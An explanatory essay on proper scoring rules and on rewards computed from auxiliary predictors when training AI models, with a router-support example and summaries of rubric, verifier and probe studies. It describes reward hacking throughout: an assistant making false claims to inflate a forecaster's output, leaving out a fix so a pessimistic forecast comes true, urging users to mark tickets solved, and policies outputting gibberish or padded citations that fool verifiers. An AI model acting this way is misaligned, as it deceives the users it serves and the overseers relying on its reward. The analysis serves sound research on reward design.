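# Proper scoring rules and rewards built on auxiliary predictors

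## Rewards that read a predictor

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast from the probability the forecaster stated and the event that followed. The rule is strictly proper if the expected score is highest only when the forecaster states the true probability. Statisticians and meteorologists have studied such rules since about 1950, mostly with human forecasters in mind. Developers now use similar formulas to train AI systems, with rewards computed from a second model's predictions, such as a judge's estimate that an answer is good, a forecast of what comes next, or the probability that some model gives to a known correct answer. The system being trained can often affect the second model or the events it predicts, and the classical guarantees do not cover that case.

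### A support assistant and its forecaster

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a chat assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next message. After the policy writes a message, code computes a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that messages with high rewards become more likely. Training aims to find the policy with the highest average reward R(x, m), over user requests x and the messages m that the policy writes in reply.

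*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) weights each sampled message in the update in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward relative to a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts at the same request. The message's quality affects its weight only through the advantage, so advice that fixed a problem and advice that merely sounded right count equally if they have the same advantage.

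Suppose a user tells a company's support assistant that her router drops the connection every evening. It will take days to learn whether the assistant's reply helped, which is a long time to wait for a reward, so the company trains a second model to read the conversation and output p, its estimate of the probability that the problem will be solved within a week. This second model is an auxiliary predictor, meaning a model, or a part of the policy, whose predictions go into the policy's reward. The outcome y, observed a week later, is 1 if the problem was solved and 0 if it wasn't. Let q be the actual probability that the problem will be solved, including the effect of everything the assistant said and did, which nobody observes directly.

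Real systems come close to this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji, and used its output as one of the rewards for a chat model. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a situation closer to the router case, in which a customer asks a chatbot about three products whose specifications only the chatbot can see, then buys one or none. Her payoff is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product fails her requirement. If it meets her requirement, her payoff is the lowest price among the products that do, divided by the price she paid. If she rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, her rating depends on her forecast of how the purchase will turn out, so the auxiliary predictor is a person, here simulated by a language model.

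The company in the router example wants solved problems, but it rewards a proxy, a number that it hopes will move with solved problems. Reward hacking occurs when the trained reward rises while the intended objective stagnates or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives a stricter definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

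In the router example, one policy might give sound instructions and admit that they could fail, so that p and q are both 0.6. Another might assure the user that the fault is already gone, so that p is 0.9 and q is 0.2. A reward equal to p ranks the second policy higher, although its q is lower.

### Four rewards from one forecast

Let S(p, y) be the score a scoring rule gives report p when y occurs. Under the quadratic rule, S(p, y) = −(p − y)², a perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident wrong one scores −1. The company could use the forecast itself as the assistant's reward. It could instead wait a week and use the forecast's score, or flip the sign and reward the forecast's error. Or it could run the predictor twice, first on the user's complaint alone (giving p₀) and then with the assistant's reply included (giving p₁), and reward the improvement. If the reply moves the forecast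 from 0.4 to 0.7, the rewards are as follows.

| Reward | Formula | Problem solved (y = 1) | Problem unsolved (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | p₁ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score | S(p₁, y) | −0.09 | −0.49 |
| Error | −S(p₁, y) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Improvement | S(p₁, y) − S(p₀, y) | 0.27 | −0.33 |

The output reward is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on the outcome. The score does depend on the outcome, but it isn't higher just because the problem was solved. A forecast of 0.05 for a router that stays broken scores −0.0025, which is better than the −0.09 for a forecast of 0.7 and a router that works.

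All four forms are in use. Ordinary reward models and AI judges supply the output reward. Training a policy on its own certainty also uses this form. In one version that Yang and colleagues describe, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the policy gave to that answer.

The score form appears when trainers ask a model to state its confidence along with its answer and then grade the stated number. It also appears in rewards based on reference answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines one such reward as the log-probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after writing out some reasoning. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a prediction by the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, with the reference answer as the outcome. Because the trainers fixed that answer beforehand, the reward rises with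 one probability, and there is almost no distinction between output and score.

An agent gets a curiosity reward for reaching observations that a predictor failed to predict. Rewarding prediction error makes more sense for a system that has to explore than for a help desk.

The improvement form has an exact counterpart in *RLP* (2025), a method for training a language model to think before it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). With x for the token, c for the thought and "past" for the text so far, the reward is

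r(c) = log p(x | past, c) − log p̄(x | past),

where p̄ comes from a baseline that sees no thought. VR-CLI, one of the methods in the survey by Yang and colleagues, pays for a story plan by how much more predictable the plan makes the real next chapter to a frozen story generator. Its measure is perplexity, which falls as the model gives the text higher probability, and the reward is 100 times the fraction by which the plan lowers it.

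### What an optimizer can move

Each of these rewards depends on the forecast p, and all but the first also depend on y. The forecast depends on the predictor's inputs and trained parameters. So a policy might raise its reward through the report, the outcome, the predictor's inputs or the predictor's parameters. Manipulation here means doing so in a way the designer did not want.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple test for whether a system could have an incentive to influence a variable. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the policy's action to the reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, since the effect along it might be zero.

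When the policy writes the report, the report is the easiest thing to tamper with. For example, an assistant that has to add its own forecast to each reply could write 0.99 when its evidence supports 0.6. This would change the number without changing the advice, the router or the user's prospects.

Influencing the outcome is harder to classify, because that is the assistant's job. Nobody objects when good instructions raise q. But a reward for accuracy can lead the assistant to make success less likely. For example, after forecasting a 5% chance of success, it might make the forecast come true by leaving out the one setting that would have fixed the fault.

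An assistant can mislead the predictor through its inputs. Suppose it writes "I have reset the line from our end", which it cannot do. A predictor that takes the sentence as evidence will raise p. Everitt and colleagues give a cruder example, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The assistant's case is less clear-cut because the predictor needs the reply as an input, since good instructions are real evidence that the problem will go away. Liang and colleagues draw a distinction that seems right, which is that a message may properly change the forecast by changing what the user will do next, but should not change the forecast of what a given action will achieve once taken.

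The assistant can influence the predictor's parameters when the company retrains the predictor every week on tickets that users have marked as solved. If the assistant urges people to press "solved" before they have tested anything, those tickets become training data, and later versions of the predictor will give high forecasts to similar replies. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. The influence is more direct when the policy and the predictor share parameters, as with the reference-answer rewards, because every update to the policy also updates the predictor. This is often harmless or even intended. Several of those methods include a term that trains the model to give the reference answer a higher probability, which is ordinary learning from examples.

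Some of these paths are easy to remove. Freezing the predictor removes the path through its parameters. Hiding the reply from the predictor removes the path through its inputs, but this is useless under the output reward because p would no longer depend on the reply, and good and bad advice would earn the same reward. The predictor receives both the evidence of good work and the false claim about the line reset through the reply.

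*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts hacks by whether they exploit surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding software. That is a good way to catalogue observed hacks, but the causal division is more useful for rewards with a formula, because one can check each path against it.

### Who predicts and who collects

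*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the classical arrangement, in which a forecaster quotes a distribution P, the event x occurs, and the same forecaster receives the reward S(P, x). The arrangement also rests on an assumption, usually unstated, that neither the forecaster nor the principal (the party who asks for the forecast and pays for it) can influence the event. This is reasonable when the event is tomorrow's rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit version of the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

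The router example breaks the first assumption, because the predictor makes the forecast and the assistant receives the reward. This can be missed because the predictor may well have had a proper training objective of its own. Han and colleagues, for example, trained their heart-emoji classifier with binary cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. That objective gave the classifier every reason to be accurate about the replies in its training data, but it gave no such reason to the chat model, whose reward was the classifier's output. The classifier's raw output would also overstate the real frequency of hearts unless someone rescaled it, because hearts follow about 0.1% of messages in production and the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training set. The second assumption fails here as well, since a reply affects how its reader reacts.

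When a policy states its confidence in its own answer, it both makes the prediction and receives the reward, as in the classical case. But the event it predicts is "my answer is correct", and it wrote the answer, so it breaks the second assumption, that the predictor does not influence the event. Public forecasts break this assumption through the report alone. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while the newspaper's readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that a strictly proper rule can give an expert whose prediction affects the outcome a reason to manipulate the world.

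In other set-ups, the thought or plan cannot change the event being predicted. In *RLP* the next token comes from existing text, and in VR-CLI someone has already written the next chapter. How the thought or plan affects the predictor remains open.

The most extreme rewards use no independent event. A reward for the policy's own certainty has no outcome to check against. Majority voting, which Yang and colleagues also describe, creates an outcome by having the policy answer the same question many times and using the most common answer as the label. Each attempt that matches the label earns a reward of 1. Because the policy supplies both the prediction and the event, it can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

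The definition of hackability does little to sort these rewards into safe and unsafe. Skalse and colleagues proved that, once every randomized policy is allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Practically every proxy is hackable in this sense, including some that may do little harm, because the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, not that training would ever move from one to the other. For each of the four forms, it is more useful to ask which behaviour earns the most reward, given the paths that remain open. More optimization pushes the policy toward that behaviour, though training may stop well short of it or the policy may lack the skill for it.

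## Strictly proper scoring rules and what they leave open

A forecaster who cannot change the event can choose only which number to report, and the most profitable choice depends on how the payment varies with that number.

### Paying for an honest number

Suppose a forecaster reports p for an event of probability q. She receives S(p, 1) if the event happens and S(p, 0) if it doesn't. Her expected score weights the two payments by how likely they are:

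q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0).

A rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Strictness matters because, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, a constant payment is also proper but gives the forecaster no reason to tell the truth.

The quadratic rule from the router example, S(p, y) = −(p − y)², is also called the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. (Some texts, including Gneiting and Raftery, add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every number below.) If q = 0.7, an honest report scores −0.09 with probability 0.7 and −0.49 with probability 0.3, which averages −0.21. A report of 0.9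 scores −0.01 or −0.81 with the same probabilities, which averages −0.25. The exaggerated report scores 0.08 higher than the honest one when the event happens, but 0.32 lower when it doesn't.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is also strictly proper, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers use it to train large language models on text.

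The absolute-error score, S(p, y) = −|p − y|, replaces the square in the Brier score with an absolute value, which makes it improper. Its expected value, −q + (2q − 1)p, is linear in p, so the best report is 1 if q is above 0.5 and 0 if q is below. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents the same rule in a more tempting form, equal to S plus 1, in which a meteorologist earns p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry.

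Expected scores when q = 0.7:

| Report p | Absolute error | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Improper scoring rules are sometimes used in practice. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) includes a proof that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites on the Cultivate Labs platform was not proper.

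A proper rule can also stop being proper when it is multiplied by a factor that varies with the outcome, though multiplying it by a positive constant is harmless. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when built on a proper rule. For a single Brier-scored forecast with a reference of 0.2, the skill score is 1 − (p − y)²/(0.2 − y)². The denominator is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the same error is penalized 16 times as heavily when it doesn't. A forecaster who knows that q = 0.5 does best by reporting about 0.06. The distortion fades when the score pools many independent forecasts, because the denominator then hardly depends on any one outcome.

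### A convex curve and its tangents

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one construction produces all of them. John McCarthy published a version in 1956 without a proof. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he would state his actual probabilities. He added that Gleason had found an error affecting the case of two possible outcomes, but that he himself "had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue". Savage gave a fuller account in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a general theorem that covers the two-outcome case.

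The construction starts with a convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downward. For a report p, draw the tangent to the curve at p. The height of the tangent above 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height above 0 is the payment if it doesn't. In symbols, with G′ for the slope,

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p) and S(p, 0) = G(p) − p G′(p).

Every such rule is proper, and it is strictly proper if the curve has no straight segments. Conversely, every proper rule comes from some convex G, provided that its scores are finite, except that it may give −∞ when the forecast assigned probability zero to the outcome that occurred. Where G has a corner, any line that touches the corner and never rises above the curve can serve as the tangent.

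The Brier score comes from the curve G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is 0 at both ends and dips to −0.25 in the middle. At p = 0.9 its height is −0.09 and its slope is 0.8. The tangent there reaches −0.01 at the right edge and −0.81 at the left edge, which are the two scores from the example above. The expected score from reporting 0.9 is the average of these two scores, weighted by q and 1 − q, so it equals the tangent's height at q. When q = 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.9 expects −0.25, the height of the tangent, while an honest forecaster expects −0.21, the height of the curve. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so lying never raises the expected score.

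The argument also works in the other direction. For each fixed report, the expected score is a straight line as q varies. Under a proper rule, an honest report gets the highest of these lines at each q, so G is their upper edge. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) uses this to explain why convexity recurs in the theory of truthful payments: the upper edge of a family of straight lines can only bend upward. If the rule is strictly proper, G also has no straight stretches. If G were straight from 0.4 to 0.6, one line would touch it all the way along, and a forecaster facing q = 0.5 could report 0.45 without lowering her expected score.

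### What remains after an honest report

The gap between the curve and the tangent is the penalty for misreporting. Write D(p, q) for the gap above q when the report is p. Then, for every proper rule,

expected score = G(q) − D(p, q).

For Brier, the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Multiplying out gives p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). So the expected score is

−q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

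For the logarithmic rule, G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the negative of Shannon's entropy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Propriety requires only that the penalty be smallest at p = q. It doesn't prevent anyone from raising G(q). The proof that honest reporting maximizes the expected score compares different reports at the same q, so G(q) is the same for all of them and cancels. This relies on McCarthy's assumption that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. If the forecaster can change q, G(q) becomes part of what she maximizes.

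Under the Brier rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.25 when the event's probability q is 0.5, and −0.09 when q is 0.9 or 0.1. If she can influence the event, she gains the same 0.16 by moving q from 0.5 to either of those values. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company whose staff can bet on whether a product will be released successfully, where someone able to sabotage the release could profit from doing so. A forecaster can also influence the outcome through the principal. Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an agent rewarded for accuracy has a reason to steer its principal toward the actions with the most predictable results.

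A level G would ensure that nobody gains by moving q, but no strictly proper rule has one, because strict propriety requires G to bend everywhere. Giving up strictness doesn't help much. If G is a straight line from 0 to 1, its tangent at every point in between is that same line, so every report short of complete certainty earns the same payments and the forecaster has no reason to choose one over another. Scaling down all the payments doesn't help either, because it reduces the gain from moving q and the penalty for lying in the same proportion.

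The bend in G also gives the forecaster a reason to gather information. Suppose it rains on half of all nights, and she can buy a radar that shows her each evening whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.9. Without the radar, her best report is 0.5, which scores −0.25 on average. With it, she expects −0.09. The gain of 0.16 a night gives her a reason to buy the radar, which would be worth nothing to her if G were straight. McCarthy had this use in mind. His letter describes a second problem, how to get the weatherman to run the experiments his client would have chosen if the client had borne the costs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* likewise interprets D as the value of new information to the expert.

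So the score is the same for finding out that the chance of rain is 0.1 as for lowering a probability from 0.5 to 0.1. A weather forecaster can only do the first. The support assistant could get the same score either by diagnosing the fault better or by making sure that the router stays broken.

### Tilting the curve

A designer who knows which outcome is better can also add an amount to the reward that depends only on the outcome. In the classical theory, this leaves the rule essentially unchanged because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains, the expert has no control over the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if they differ only by such an amount and a positive scale factor. If the expert can influence the outcome, however, equivalent rules can reward very different actions.

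*The geometry of proper scoring rules* shows that the addition leaves the misreporting penalty unchanged and shifts the honest-score curve G by the expected value of the added amount. With two outcomes, that expected value is a straight line in q, so the designer can tilt G but cannot remove its curvature.

If the company adds a bonus of 1 to the Brier score whenever the router gets fixed, the honest-score curve becomes −q(1 − q) + q = q². This rises steadily from q = 0 to q = 1, so an honest assistant never gains by making success less likely. Shi and colleagues call mechanisms that give no incentive for undesirable actions "principal-aligned", and characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property. They also prove an "overpayment" result about the cost of such mechanisms when there are many agents.

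Under the tilted curve, equal improvements still add unequal amounts to the expected reward. Raising the chance of a fix from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. If the assistant has to divide its effort among several customers, it gets more reward for making likely fixes nearly certain than for improving the odds in difficult cases, even if the company values all fixes equally. To tilt the curve, the designer must also know which outcome to favour. That is easy for a broken router but harder for a question such as whether a bank will fail next month, where the principal may want only the forecast.

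### Near zero and one

The choice of rule matters most for events that are almost certain or almost impossible. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, she scores −0.98 under the Brier rule and −4.6 under the logarithmic rule. If she gave it a 0.01% chance, her Brier score is hardly any worse, at −0.9998, but her logarithmic score drops to −9.2. If she gave it a 0% chance, she scores −1 under the Brier rule and −∞ under the logarithmic rule.

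Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Schervish that explains the difference. Under some technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of simple rules, one for each threshold between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.3 matches a client who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 0.3, and who suffers only if the forecast leads him to the wrong choice. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. It therefore suits a principal who cares whether the chance of a danger is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

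Two strictly proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that the difference can persist with unlimited data. For an event with probability q = 0.1, reporting 0.1 is optimal under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. Compared with that report, a forecaster who says 0.001 loses about 0.010 in expectation under the Brier rule, and one who says 0.25 loses 0.023. Under the logarithmic rule, the first loses 0.37 and the second 0.07.

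The rules also differ in how much a forecaster can gain by changing q. When an honest forecaster lowers q from 0.01 to 0.001, her expected score rises by 0.009 under Brier and by 0.048 under the logarithmic rule. Those gains are about 4% of the gain from moving q from an even chance to certainty under Brier, and about 7% under the logarithmic rule.

Boundedness, meaning that scores stay within fixed limits, matters in practice because a single confident mistake under the unbounded logarithmic rule can outweigh many ordinary scores. Theorists often work around this problem. *U-Calibration* (2023) mostly considers rules with values between −1 and 1, while Frongillo and Kash allow infinite scores essentially only to accommodate the logarithmic rule.

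The other reason is that, under a bounded rule, a large enough bonus for success always outweighs the reward for making failure more certain. The slope of G at any point equals S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), the difference between the two scores, and a bounded rule limits this difference. For the Brier score, a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, no finite bonus is enough, because the slope is ln(q/(1 − q)), which falls without limit as q approaches 0. With a bonus of 1, an honest forecaster still gains by lowering q whenever it is below 0.27. A bonus of 5 shrinks this range to values below 0.007 but doesn't remove it. This matters when a language model earns reward both for a correct answer and for its stated confidence, because on a hard question its chance of being right may well be that low.

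### Calibration and accuracy

We can check whether a scoring rule is proper before anyone makes a forecast, but we need a record of forecasts and outcomes to check whether a forecaster is calibrated. She is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she said 0.7, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The forecaster without a radar, who says 0.5 every evening, is perfectly calibrated because it rains half the time, but her forecasts aren't very informative. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. With the radar, her forecasts remain calibrated and become sharper, and her average Brier score improves from −0.25 to −0.09.

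Propriety doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes, but her belief may be wrong. If she sincerely believes 0.9 when q is 0.7, she will report 0.9, and her Brier loss will be 0.04 higher on average than if she had reported 0.7. Someone who reported 0.9 without believing it would lose the same amount, so we can't tell an honest mistake from a lie by the score.

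For a trained predictor, Waghmare and Ziegel state that a rule is strictly proper if and only if the predictor with the best expected score is always the one that gives the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. The expectation is over the distribution that the data come from. A model fitted to a finite sample may not give the true probabilities, and different proper rules then tend to produce different errors. The result also applies to a fixed distribution, but a policy under training may start to produce inputs that were rare or absent in the predictor's data.

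Average scores from different sets of events are also hard to compare because, as Gneiting and Raftery caution, they mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the events were. Consider two forecasters who know only how often it rains where they live. Under the Brier score, one who says 0.02 every morning in a desert where it rains on 2% of days averages about −0.02, while one who says 0.5 every morning in a place where it rains on half of all days averages −0.25. When a policy can affect the events it forecasts, its score may rise during training because its forecasts have improved or because the events have become easier to predict.

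A calibration check would not reveal that the support assistant is leaving out the crucial setting. Suppose the assistant forecasts a 2% chance of success, and 2% of such routers recover on their own. Its forecasts are then honest, calibrated and sharp, and its average Brier score is −0.02. If it had given every customer its best advice and raised the chance of a fix to 70%, honest forecasts would have earned a lower average score of −0.21.

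## Using the predictor's output as the reward

Under the output reward, the policy receives the predictor's output p, regardless of the outcome y. As a scoring rule, this would be S(p, y) = p, and a forecaster scored by it would always report 1. The reward is informative only because p comes from a separate model rather than from the policy.

### What a proper loss guarantees

Suppose the company trains its predictor on past support conversations with the Brier score. Because that score is strictly proper, a flexible predictor with enough data will report p close to q on similar conversations. The assistant's average reward is

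mean p = mean q + mean (p − q),

where each mean is over the replies that the assistant currently writes. The predictor's training keeps the last term near zero for past replies. The assistant's training raises the whole sum for new replies, and a reply that the predictor overrates by 0.1 gains as much reward as one that is better by 0.1. Since y never enters, nothing in the assistant's training penalizes the gap.

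A proper loss also puts little weight on rare errors. Suppose the assistant's replies to router complaints fall into three kinds before training:

| Reply | Share of ordinary replies | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Careful diagnosis | 29.9% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False claim of a line reset | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Over ordinary replies, the mean of p exceeds the mean of q by less than 0.001, which is too small to distinguish from random variation even in a test on 10,000 replies. Correcting the error on false claims would improve the predictor's average Brier score by only 0.0006. Now suppose the company samples several ordinary replies to each complaint and sends the one with the highest p.

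| Reply sent | Mean p | Mean q |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Best of 16 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Best of 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A little search helps customers because it mostly finds careful diagnoses, but heavy search finds the false claim almost every time and leaves fewer routers fixed than no search at all.

This failure would disappear if the predictor were calibrated even among the few replies it rates at 0.95, since 95% of those would then work. Calibration is harder to maintain during reinforcement learning, which changes how often the policy writes each kind of reply. A predictor that was right on average for the old mixture can be far off for the new one.

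### Rubrics and the models that mark them

When no program can check an answer, trainers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with such rewards on medical and science questions. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt, and varied only the verifier. Before training, their weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical and 76% of science judgements. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

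Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had credited since the last check and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak verifier's mistakes therefore made up a growing part of what the policy was learning, as one would expect if training selects for them. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier to about the same extent in medicine. Typically, the weak verifier credited a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or credited a claim that the response only implied. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

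Problems remained even with a better verifier, because the rubric was itself a proxy for quality. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the models on the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of prompts when they marked by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once and describe the link between this imbalance and the longer, less accurate answers as a correlation.

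Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same divergence with a different policy and a different reference judge. On a set of hard medical questions, the stronger reference judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They then removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single criterion counted every time. In the science runs with the largest model, the stronger judge's score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Random removal makes shortcuts less reliable, but a response can still earn a high reward through a shortcut that satisfies many criteria at once.

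### An accurate verifier can be easy to fool

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's answer with a known one. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones written in an unexpected form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, therefore used a language model to recheck the rejected answers. With an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters doing the rechecking, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, up from 55.0% with the program alone.

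They then fine-tuned the second marker on labelled examples. Among answers the program had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. After about 450 training iterations, however, the policy's reward rose sharply, while the quality of its answers as judged by GPT-4o, the researchers' reference, showed no matching improvement and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish, which the marker accepted as correct. The policy's best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely better than with the program alone.

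The original marker was also vulnerable, and in a separate test it accepted meaningless symbols 24% of the time, although the policy never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this exploit, so a training run without visible hacking is poor evidence that a stronger policy would not hack the marker. They had more success with xVerify, a verifier that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. With xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. They argue that written reasoning gives an attacker more opportunity to influence the verdict. That is plausible, but the version of xVerify they trained against was also more accurate than the fine-tuned marker and twice its size, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

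### Degraded verifiers and an exact checker

In all these experiments, the reference is another language model, which may also have been wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose correct answers can be computed. A list of rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a given decision. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, has to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. Its true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of features that matter that it cites).

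The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps against each of seven degraded verifiers, while the exact checker scored every response without affecting training. The true reward on unseen rule lists started at 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | True reward at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Outdated rule list | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Features merged into coarse groups | 0.844, 0.806 |
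| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.667, 0.639 |

(Two figures are two runs.)

The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the policy learned to pad its citations. In one run, it went from citing about five features to almost nine. In the other, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on unseen rule lists while the true reward fell to 0.667. The recall verifier also failed to penalize irrelevant features and produced the same padding.

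The outdated rule list gave scores far below the true ones, yet training against it worked about as well as training against the exact checker. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an error that lowers all of their scores equally has no effect. The harm depends on how often the verifier prefers the worse of two responses. Arunkumar and colleagues call this rate the selection error and measure it before training, using explanations of known quality. The sufficiency verifier's selection error was 0.21, while the language-model judge's was 0.09 on the training tasks.

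They also found that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrate responses did 2.3 times as much harm as verifiers that underrate them. The policy can learn to produce whatever responses a verifier overrates, whereas underrating mostly leaves good responses unrewarded. When they repeated the experiment with other software and models, overrating still did more harm, but the size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier had lowered true reward by 0.22 in the original runs but lowered it by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten repetitions, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

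### Probes on a frozen model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report an apparent success with this form of reward. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to make fewer false factual claims. Their predictors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When a probe flagged a claim as doubtful, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes scored any retraction or correction. Computing these rewards cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with search throughout.

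The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also sampled 32 candidate corrections and used the probes to choose among them. The 58% reduction is therefore weaker evidence of how well the probes withstand training than it seems.

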